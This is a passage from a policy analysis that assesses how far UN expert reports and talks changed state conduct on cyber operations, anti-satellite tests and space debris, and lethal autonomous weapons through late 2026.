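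In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. One explanation is that China kept the pledge until relations worsened, with Washington imposing tariffs on Chinese goods that year. Another is that the theft never stopped but passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers who they said had worked with the ministry in a campaign lasting from 2006 to 2018, which favours the second explanation for at least one group.

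The pledge probably had some effect. Reuters reported that breaches fell most steeply in the summer before the summit, when the threat of sanctions was greatest. This timing makes it hard to separate the effect of the pledge from the effects of the threat and of an army reform that Xi wanted for his own reasons. Even on a generous reading, the effect lasted only two or three years.

The UN norms were broader than the US–China pledge and had much weaker backing. The pledge covered one kind of conduct and bound two governments that could each hurt the other economically, with private companies monitoring the results. A government that breaks the infrastructure norm may also face sanctions, as Iran and Russia have, but these have usually come months or years after the attack and have not prevented further attacks.

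### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism held its first plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026 and agreed the provisional agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries by consensus. This was progress because an organisational session in March had ended without agreement even on the July agenda, as Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes.

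The old disagreement about new rules also carried over into the Mechanism. In March some twenty delegations wanted it to concentrate on practical implementation, and several proposed applying the norms to hypothetical scenarios. Only China stressed that developing the framework further was equally important. In July the Russian delegation argued for legally binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to NAIIS, a Russian association for information security. Russia already has a draft treaty concept, co-sponsored, according to Kastelic, by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela.

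A binding treaty would answer the complaint that the norms have no legal force, but it would not by itself solve the recurring problems of detecting and proving incidents. The governments that Western states accuse most often are also among the strongest supporters of a treaty. They may sincerely want law that binds everyone, or they may see treaty talks as a way to avoid discussing existing commitments.

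The Mechanism will do its detailed work in two thematic groups, one on specific security problems and one on helping states improve their defences. Several Western governments want the first group to start with ransomware and the protection of infrastructure, which would at least draw attention to the norm that states have broken most often. Russia and Iran wanted every topic to require consensus.

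Companies and researchers hold most of the evidence about attacks, but many will struggle to take part. Member states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied for accreditation. A single objection was enough, and the objecting state did not have to give a reason. EU Cyber Direct reports that the chair's talks with the objecting states changed nobody's position. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, but delegations still disagreed at the end of the July plenary about whether these informal meetings could hear from experts excluded from the plenary.

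## Whether conduct in space changed after the expert reports

When a government destroys a satellite in a test, military radars detect the fragments within hours, and the United States publishes the orbits of the larger pieces. Researchers can therefore compare the dates of these tests with the dates of UN reports, which they can rarely do for cyber operations. Other conduct in orbit is harder to judge, because outsiders seldom learn whether one government privately warned another before its satellite approached the other's.

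### What the 2013 experts recommended

The 2012–2013 space group included officials from Russia, China and the United States. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space* (2013), they recommended that states:

- publish their space policies, including those on security, and report what they spend on military space activities;
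- share information about their satellites' orbits, warn of possible collisions and register what they launch with the UN;
- announce launches in advance;
- warn other states about manoeuvres that might endanger those states' satellites, and about dangerous re-entries and emergencies;
- avoid deliberately destroying satellites or rocket stages in ways that leave long-lived debris;
- consider inviting foreign experts to launch sites and control centres.

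The recommendation against destroying satellites had an exception. A government that decided it had to do so should notify the states that might be affected and destroy the satellite at an altitude low enough for the fragments to fall out of orbit soon.

The experts also said that such measures should be "clear, practical and proven", which they took to mean that at least one state had already shown that a measure worked. They noted that governments were already announcing some launches, sharing tracking data and publishing space policies. Compliance with much of the list was therefore likely to be good from the day they adopted it, as Downs and his colleagues would predict. Whether more states later took the measures that few were taking in 2013 is better evidence of the report's effect.

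### What governments did next

UN-Space, which coordinates the space work of UN agencies, reviewed the recommendations in April 2016. The Secretary-General updated its findings in the United Nations' *Transparency and confidence-building measures in outer space activities* (2017).

Reporting on military spending was the most informative item, because it would have been new for almost every government. UNODA began asking them for the figures in 2015, and two years later none had provided any.

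Registration looked much better, but the 2013 experts endorsed a system that already worked fairly well. States had registered 90 percent of all satellites ever launched, and most parties to the Registration Convention were registering their military and intelligence satellites too. The convention dates from the 1970s and binds its parties, the General Assembly had recommended better registration practice in 2007, and UN staff had been following up with governments about missing entries since 2001.

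The UN had no system of its own for announcing launches in advance. The 138 states that had joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles, sent one another confidential notices of missile and rocket launches. China has never joined the code. The experts had cited the code as a model, so it can't count as a result of their work.

The Secretary-General also asked every government for its views, and nine replied, along with the European Union. Russia, whose diplomat had chaired the expert group, did not reply. China listed its white papers on space, talks with other countries about collision warnings, and visits by foreign officials to its launch sites. It didn't say which of these began after 2013, and it had been publishing the white papers since 2000. Britain said it had revised its published space policies since the report. France described a radar system that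 helped it warn European operators about possible collisions.

Paraguay linked its actions to the expert report most directly. It presented its accession to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty in late 2016 as a response to the experts' recommendations, and said its new space agency would review the rest. The report may have led to the accession, but Paraguay had no national satellite programme in operation.

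The picture has not improved much since. Louis Reitmann of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) judges that states have adopted few, if any, of the measures discussed in UN space security talks into national regulations. Reitmann (2025), in *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS*, wants the talks to concentrate on national implementation. (PAROS is the UN's abbreviation for preventing an arms race in outer space.)

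The recommendation to give notice of risky manoeuvres matters most to militaries, since a satellite that can approach another to inspect or refuel it could also damage it. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, cites reports that China, Russia and the United States have increasingly flown close to rivals' spacecraft, and notes that no rule explicitly obliges them to give notice. In 2025 China manoeuvred a satellite launched to test refuelling in orbit but released little information about it, and American experts speculated about its purpose. That March, some US officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space, although all five spacecraft involved were Chinese. The officials' complaint concerned combat training rather than a breach of the 2013 recommendations.

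Neighbouring states have sometimes secured better notice of launches by negotiating directly. China and the Philippines agreed in January 2023 to set up a launch notification system after a dispute over Chinese rocket debris in Philippine waters. Debris kept falling, and in August 2025 the Philippines asked for more precise warnings about where it would land.

In July 2025, Türkiye suggested to the current UN working group that states notify and consult one another about high-risk manoeuvres. *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025) describes this as one of several practical ideas from the session. The experts had already recommended notification of such manoeuvres in 2013, so Türkiye would have had little reason to propose it if states already treated notification as normal.

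The report did lead to more diplomacy. In 2015 the General Assembly committees that handle disarmament and the peaceful uses of space held their first joint meeting. The United States, China and Russia co-sponsored resolutions on confidence-building in 2015 and 2016, which seems unlikely now. In 2023 the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states, agreed on recommendations for carrying out the 2013 measures. But the EU's proposal for a voluntary code of conduct, an idea the experts had encouraged, failed in July 2015, when delegations from 109 states met in New York to discuss the code but did not begin negotiating it.

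### Four destroyed satellites

Four governments have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile since 2007. The debris counts below cover only pieces large enough for ground radars to track, which in low orbits means at least roughly ten centimetres across. Each test also produced many smaller fragments that can still disable a spacecraft.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Tracked debris | International guidance by then |
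|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 pieces, most still in orbit | Space agencies' debris guidelines of 2002 |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 170 pieces, all gone within two years | Also the UN debris guidelines, endorsed December 2007 |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 pieces, the last gone in 2022 | Also the 2013 expert report |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces, most since gone | Also the UN sustainability guidelines of 2019 |

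Altitude explains most of the difference in how long the debris lasted. At 250 kilometres, drag from the thin air brings most fragments down within weeks, though the impact throws some into higher orbits. At 860 kilometres, fragments can stay up for decades.

China's 2007 anti-satellite test created by far the most debris. It came before the UN had any guidelines on the subject, but China's space agency belonged to a committee whose 2002 guidelines already advised against destroying satellites in this way.

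The United States destroyed the satellite two months after the General Assembly endorsed the UN's version of the debris guidelines. It said the satellite, which had failed soon after launch, was carrying toxic fuel that might hurt people when it came down. It announced its plan in advance and waited until the satellite was low enough for most of the debris to fall quickly. The 2013 experts later recommended something similar for unavoidable break-ups, so they may have been describing an American precedent as much as setting a rule.

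India destroyed one of its own satellites in a test on 27 March 2019, during the last week of that year's expert group on space, which included an Indian expert. Patriota, the group's chair, said the test was a reminder that shooting down an object in space "is not expressly prohibited", according to Dunya News' *UN talks on space peace treaty fail to reach consensus*. He thought this strengthened the case for a treaty, but the group ended that Friday without agreement. India said it had chosen a low altitude so that the debris would fall within weeks, but some pieces stayed in orbit for three years.

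Russia's conduct is the strongest evidence against the expert groups' influence. A Russian diplomat chaired the 2013 group and sent its report to the Secretary-General. In 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite at an altitude from which debris would cross the path of the International Space Station. The crew, including two Russians, took shelter in their docked spacecraft. Russia had not warned other governments, though the 2013 group had said that states should.

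The excuses governments gave are more encouraging than the tests themselves. The United States and India pointed to the low altitude of their tests. Russia said its fragments would not endanger other spacecraft and pointed out that the United States, China and India had done the same before. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, such excuses suggest that governments accept some standard, which here comes from the debris guidelines. The 2013 experts repeated the relevant UN guideline almost word for word and added a duty to give notice, which Russia ignored.

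China has not destroyed a satellite since its 2007 test, although the United States accused it of testing an anti-satellite missile in 2014 that hit nothing. China may have held back because the debris from 2007 drew heavy criticism. It may also have already shown that the weapon worked, or not wanted to endanger its own growing fleet of satellites. No Chinese official has publicly explained the choice, so this case does not pass the test of restraint.

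### The pledge of April 2022

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destructive testing of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight to their target. The White House said it wanted this to become an international norm. That December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

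Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Of the four governments that had carried out such tests since 2007, only the United States voted in favour. Russia and China correctly objected that the resolution left states free to develop the missiles and use them in war.

By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every EU member, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Of the 37, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite, and most had no means of doing so. Their promises are therefore almost no evidence of restraint, though they may help to isolate the next government that runs a test.

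The American promise was a larger concession, though still a small one. The United States had shown in 2008 that one of its ordinary naval missile interceptors could hit a satellite. It had not repeated the exercise in fourteen years, and with more satellites than any other country, it had the most to lose from debris. But it did give up a real option, and because the promise was public, reversing it later would be embarrassing.

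The timing suggests that Russia's test, rather than a UN expert group, prompted the pledge. The 2013 experts had finished their work almost nine years earlier, and two further destructive tests had followed without any such pledge. The 2022–2023 working group on space threats did not open its first session until three weeks after Harris spoke. The United States may well have wanted something to present there, so the upcoming meeting could have affected when and how it made the announcement, but the group had not yet discussed or agreed on anything.

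The expert groups also did not supply the pledge's key wording. The 2013 report advises against destruction that leaves long-lived debris but allows destruction at low altitude when a government thinks it necessary. The pledge covers one type of weapon and makes no exception for low altitude. The American test of 2008 would probably satisfy the 2013 recommendation but would break the pledge. The White House did refer to long-lived debris, a term familiar from the UN texts, when it explained why such tests were dangerous, but space agencies had been using that language since before the expert group met.

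The strongest argument for some UN influence is that diplomats had spent years making responsible behaviour in space a normal subject of discussion. In 2020 Britain led a General Assembly resolution asking governments what they considered responsible or threatening, and the American announcement fitted that approach well. The argument is plausible, but it credits long discussion among governments more than any expert group's report.

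No government is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite in a test in the three years after the pledge. That is too short a time to prove much, since eleven years passed between the American and Indian tests without any pledge.

States that made the pledge have kept planning other weapons. France's 2025 space strategy refers to being able to "disrupt, degrade or even neutralise" an adversary's capabilities. Britain's defence review the same year suggested investing in anti-satellite weapons on Earth and in orbit. Raju points out that Britain had until then been the only permanent member of the Security Council not actively pursuing such weapons. The United States plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its new missile defence system. Those interceptors might be able to attack satellites, and testing them against one would not break the pledge, which covers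 only missiles fired from the ground.

### Why operators follow the debris guidelines

Rules on space debris, which began with engineers, have changed conduct more than the security reports have. In 1993 several space agencies formed a committee to compare research on debris. Its members now include the American, Russian, Chinese, Indian and European agencies. In 2002 the committee agreed on guidelines that advised operators to drain leftover fuel so that dead rockets don't explode, and to remove objects from crowded low orbits within 25 years after their missions end.

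The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus, turned these into seven shorter guidelines in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed them that December. The UN version left out the 25-year figure. It added little technical content, but it brought the agencies' advice to governments that had no seat on their committee.

The European Space Agency (ESA) measures how well operators follow the advice. Its 2025 *Space Environment Report* found that about 90 percent of rocket bodies in low orbits met the old 25-year limit, and about 80 percent met the five-year limit ESA adopted for its own missions in 2023. ESA found that compliance was improving slowly, especially among commercial operators, but not fast enough to stop the amount of debris from growing. Radars were tracking about 40,000 objects, of which about 11,000 were working satellites.

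These rates don't show how much the guidelines achieved. A satellite at 500 kilometres can meet the 25-year limit without any action by its operator, because air resistance will bring it down in time. Many of the satellites launched in recent years belong to large commercial networks in such orbits, so compliance would have risen even without the guidelines.

ESA's earlier figures, from 2020, show the difference between low and geostationary orbits more clearly. They cover satellites launched over the previous decade into low orbits where they would not come down naturally within 25 years. Only 15 to 30 percent of these had tried to comply with the 25-year limit, and 5 to 20 percent had succeeded. In geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where television satellites sit, 85 to 100 percent of satellites reaching the end of their lives had tried to move out of the way, and 60 to 90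 percent had succeeded.

Operators in geostationary and low orbit had the same UN guidelines but different incentives. Geostationary positions are scarce and valuable, and a dead satellite drifting through that orbit threatens the companies that left it there. In low orbit, an operator pays for the extra fuel needed to dispose of a satellite, while every other operator shares the benefit.

National regulators can change that calculation. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, required new satellites in low orbits to come down within five years of finishing their work. Companies must show how they will do this to get a licence. This made voluntary guidelines enforceable against companies without a treaty, the step that Reitmann finds missing in space security.

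The European Commission proposed a law in June 2025 that would go further by requiring operators that do business in the EU, wherever they are based, to limit debris and avoid collisions. SpaceX called some requirements infeasible, and the US State Department objected to "unacceptable regulatory burdens" on American companies, which suggests that governments resist debris rules more when someone plans to enforce them.

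In June 2019, the UN committee in Vienna added to its debris guidelines 21 more on the long-term sustainability of space activities. They ask governments to supervise their national operators, improve registration, share orbital data and check for possible collisions. Russia, China and the United States accepted them. No one publishes a compliance rate for the full set, and ESA's figures on clearing orbits mostly concern the older guidelines.

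The 2013 security experts probably influenced practice most through these guidelines. According to the United Nations, the Vienna committee tried to put many of the experts' recommendations into effect through its work on sustainability. Peter Martinez was South Africa's expert in the 2013 group while he chaired the Vienna working group that drafted the guidelines. In July 2026 he told diplomats in Geneva that people in both bodies had worked to align the experts' report and the guidelines, as Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) records. He now works for the foundation, an American space policy organisation.

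### The 2024 report

After failures in 2019 and 2023, an expert group on space reached consensus again in 2024. Its members were considering a possible treaty, and they agreed on a substantive report by lowering their ambitions for the text. They treated the document as a store of ideas, as Reitmann describes it, and did not seek consensus on every part, so an expert could accept the report without accepting every proposal in it.

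The report sets out options and identifies areas for further work. The experts recommended that states study it and continue considering its proposals, according to the *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025), the World Federation of United Nations Associations' briefing for student delegates.

Such a report does not settle on how states should behave, so no state can comply with it or violate it. Reitmann considers this a good model because it stops rival governments from blocking useful material. The report is useful to later negotiators, but it can't be evidence that an expert group changed what states do in orbit.

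### The working group since 2025

The current open-ended working group was supposed to bring the two sides together. Russia, China and many developing countries want a treaty against weapons in space, while Western governments mostly prefer to begin with voluntary rules on behaviour.

The first session, in April 2025, stalled on procedure because states could not agree on an agenda or on whether outside organisations could attend. Russia raised most of the objections. In July, states agreed to discuss binding rules and voluntary measures on separate tracks. Samson and West think this kept both sides in the talks, though many subjects now appear on both tracks.

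States also disagreed about the law in the July 2025 discussion. Russia said that debating how to interpret existing treaties amounted to revising them, and suggested that the Outer Space Treaty's reference to international law applies only in peacetime. Under that reading, the reference would not cover humanitarian law, which had also divided the cyber groups. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands replied that interpretation is a normal part of applying any treaty. Nobody mentioned Golden Dome by name, and the American delegation spoke only once, to exercise a right of reply.

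The United States became more openly hostile that autumn, when it and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly committee's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. They did so because the text mentions a Russian and Chinese draft treaty that Washington considers a failure.

The session of 6–10 July 2026 was more concrete. States discussed destructive activities, close approaches between satellites, self-restraint, and the protection of satellites that serve civilians. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026), a briefing for delegates, covered the same topics. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers on what the group might eventually agree. According to the Philippine space agency's account of the meeting (PhilSA, 2026), the Philippines argued that timely notice of launches is already a duty under the Outer Space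 Treaty, which requires states to act with "due regard" for others. If other states accepted this reading, launch notice, which the 2013 experts recommended as a voluntary measure, would be treated as a legal duty.

Many delegations cited the 2013 report and the sustainability guidelines, which shows that diplomats still find these texts useful. But at the same session, the foundation that Martinez represents was still asking states to register military satellites promptly, announce manoeuvres and avoid creating long-lived debris. Most of its requests repeat what the experts recommended thirteen years earlier.

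The group's second year ended with the November 2026 session in Geneva. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a report by the defence news site Breaking Defense, says the talks had yielded "arguably very little". Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, who has followed the group since it began, said the rival powers seemed to be living in two different worlds. The group has until 2028 to agree on recommendations.

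## What the autonomous weapons talks changed

When governments first met in Geneva in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, the weapons were mostly still a future possibility. The group on autonomous weapons had a chance to set rules before armies came to depend on the technology, whereas the cyber and space groups tried to restrain conduct that was already common. Its work could also lead to a binding protocol to the CCW. By December 2026 the group had agreed on a good deal of text but no protocol, and reports of autonomous weapons being used in war were increasing.

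### The eleven principles and the treaty push of 2021

In 2019, the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people stay responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also call on governments to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it, to consider the risk that terrorists acquire it or hackers take it over, and to avoid describing the machines in human terms. The only principle that was new in 2019 says that interaction between humans and machines should keep the use of these weapons within the law, but it does not specify what form that interaction should take.

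Almost all of the principles' content repeats existing law or describes what a careful defence ministry would do anyway, and none of it specifies which weapons a government may not build. The principles were more useful as a starting point for drafting, and the sentence about responsibility was still in the group's drafts six years later, almost unchanged.

In December 2021 many governments, with Red Cross support, tried to open treaty negotiations at the Sixth Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years to settle the convention's larger questions. Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused, and the United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead. The parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it two weeks of meetings in 2022 (United Nations, 2022).

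In May 2021 the Red Cross proposed that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and regulate the rest. France, Germany and several other European governments adopted this two-part structure but narrowed the ban to weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The whole group agreed to something close to this in its 2023 report, which said that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration and area of operation of the others.

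The narrow version was easier to accept because the law already forbids using such weapons. It would still help if governments agreed on which systems that ban covers, but the 2023 report did not settle that.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, turned these ideas into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between sessions. The group discussed it in thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Support for basing a treaty on it grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was ready for negotiations, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. A year later 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, more than half of its members. Article 36 had warned that Russia, the United States or others would probably veto the move,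 or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

### What the draft lost before September 2026

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is a good baseline. It still contained a rule that went clearly beyond existing bans on use. Under this rule, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, apart from a few kept for training and for developing countermeasures.

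In den Bosch removed that rule on 3 September 2026, the day before the group's mandate ran out. The United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations states already had. He suggested the subject could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but did not block the text. Armenia said it would have liked the report to deal with transfers.

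A second change was to word order. The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use of these weapons within the law. By September the phrase was "control and human judgement". In another United Nations transcript from the same week, Israel's delegate explained that applying "human" to both words invited people to think that someone must control the weapon continuously while it operates. With the new order, the control can come from the weapon's design, its settings or the decision to launch it.

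Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. It argued that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Even the Red Cross agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. Greece and Panama preferred the old wording but accepted the new one. The change therefore weakened the text less than some others did, though it gave armed forces more room to argue that a programmer's choices months earlier count as control.

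The December draft did not include the words "predictable" and "reliable", and asked instead that users be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. Some participants complained about the omission in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The words must have been restored later, because The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats got them removed on the final day, according to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

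Citing documents and three sources who knew the closed talks, the Post described almost fifteen hours of changes, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. They also had a reference to ethical considerations removed, along with a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Austria gave a similar account a week later, telling other governments that a few unnamed delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

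The group stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September so that the meeting could run past its deadline, and adopted the report by consensus early on Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result significantly watered down but a sufficient basis for negotiations. It says that the text also lost its references to design and development, and that its legal scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law. The claim about legal scope may be slightly overstated, because In den Bosch described the adopted requirement as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict", which is narrower than the December wording but can include more than humanitarian law.

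The remaining text contained a working definition, a statement of which uses the law prohibits, the requirement of control and human judgement, and sections on reducing risk and on accountability. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, whatever their designers intended. It excludes a weapon if the people planning the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets themselves. The reading by In den Bosch, which the United Nations recorded on 4 September, implies that a missile is an autonomous weapon if it is sent to find and attack any tank in an area, but not if it is sent against one tank formation that an officer has picked out.

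Türkiye joined the consensus that evening only after putting its own reading on record. It said that words such as "must" restated obligations that states already had, and applied to each state only as far as its own obligations went. It also said that the phrase "control and human judgement" created no new standard. Consensus can hide disagreement, in this case about the one part of the text that grew firmer, the paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons. The December draft said that states "should" carry out these reviews. Türkiye counted the paragraph among those that used "must", but said that each state would review weapons only as its own obligations required.

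### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what the group would do next. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

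Russia held up the opening of the talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Most parties backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but about a dozen preferred a one-year deadline.

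The rest of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The fullest account is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law and wants a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports how the wording changed:

| When | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
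| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same instrument without the presumption |
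| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

According to Løvold, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given it no instructions to agree to any negotiations. He also blames the United States, but all the objections he describes from the last night came from Russia.

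Other reports confirm the conference's outcome, but not each step that led to it. The legal news service Jurist cites the conference's draft final document and reports that the group received a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. After the drafting, the parties will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

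Russia had set out its reasoning in September, at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. Autonomous weapons might even reduce harm to civilians. People should keep control of them, but each state should choose how. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and called it counterproductive to take the subject anywhere other than the CCW. (Inside the CCW, Russia can block any decision.)

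The United States also relied on existing law and preferred voluntary norms, with each government setting its own controls. Both positions have some basis, since humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. It is less clear whether such general rules are specific enough for a machine that picks targets after its operators have lost contact with it.

The seven states that led the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argued that the existing laws of war were not enough because governments had written them for human decision-makers. Austria had warned in September that without a common text each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also predicted that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the questions the last one had left open. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained after the conference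 that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni told reporters that the next phase would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it only regulates, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If he is right, the division between prohibited and regulated weapons will guide the work even though the mandate no longer mentions it. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

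The wording partly supports both readings of the outcome. The parties asked the group to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and to elaborate an instrument in 2026. On paper, each mandate came a little closer to a treaty. But the governments that blocked a treaty in 2021 can still reverse any concession they made in 2026, because in 2028 every party will again have to agree on whether the text is binding.

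### What governments changed at home

The United States has the best-known national policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the directive does not ban such weapons.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, two years before governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW, and that version already contained the phrase about human judgement. The Biden administration's January 2023 revision added ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted for itself in 2020. The directive is therefore poor evidence that the Geneva principles changed American policy. American policy seems largely to have influenced the Geneva talks instead, since the September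 2026 elements gave "human judgement" roughly the place it had in the 2012 directive.

The policy is now changing, for reasons that have little to do with the UN. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Washington Post report. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the policy's definitions and notes that people still do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement has persisted through a decade of talks about the term's meaning.

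Other American decisions in 2026 favoured faster deployment. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's terms, which barred it from using the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged the governments meeting in Geneva that week to push back. On 30 September, less than four weeks after the United States joined the consensus on the elements, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

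None of this breaches the elements, which allow states to build and use autonomous weapons within the law, but it suggests that the United States gave up very little by accepting the text.

In 2020 the group's chair invited national commentaries on how states put the guiding principles into practice, and a number of governments replied. Most of the practice they could cite was existing law and policy. The cyber groups received similar answers when they asked for accounts of implementation, and these replies are weak evidence for the same reason.

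One guiding principle says that states should determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, already had that duty. The United States, which never joined the protocol, has reviewed the legality of its weapons since the 1970s. The principle could have mattered most to the many governments that have no regular review procedure, but no government is publicly known to have created one because of it. Nor is any known to have rejected or redesigned a weapon and cited the principles as its reason.

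### What armies are using

Sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) says that armies are now deploying them, and gives Ukraine as its example. The same month, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the risks had intensified, but they had not confirmed any use in battle, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that activists said drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed.

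Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Many of the drones in Ukraine that people describe as AI weapons have a pilot who chooses the target and software that flies the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. Under the September 2026 definition, such a drone is probably not an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the specific target. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. That would meet the definition, though Ukraine has an interest in publicising the claim and outsiders cannot easily check how often the drone works that way. Both armies have a strong incentive to give drones more autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link is much harder to jam.

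Armies also use AI to propose targets that a person then attacks. The Post reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began the day after the Pentagon rejected the company's limits. Israel has used AI widely in its operations in Gaza. As long as people order the strikes, these systems fall outside the group's definition, even if those people spend little time checking the AI's suggestions. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks with the wider debate on military AI. The deleted requirement for people to review targets identified by AI would have come closest to doing so.

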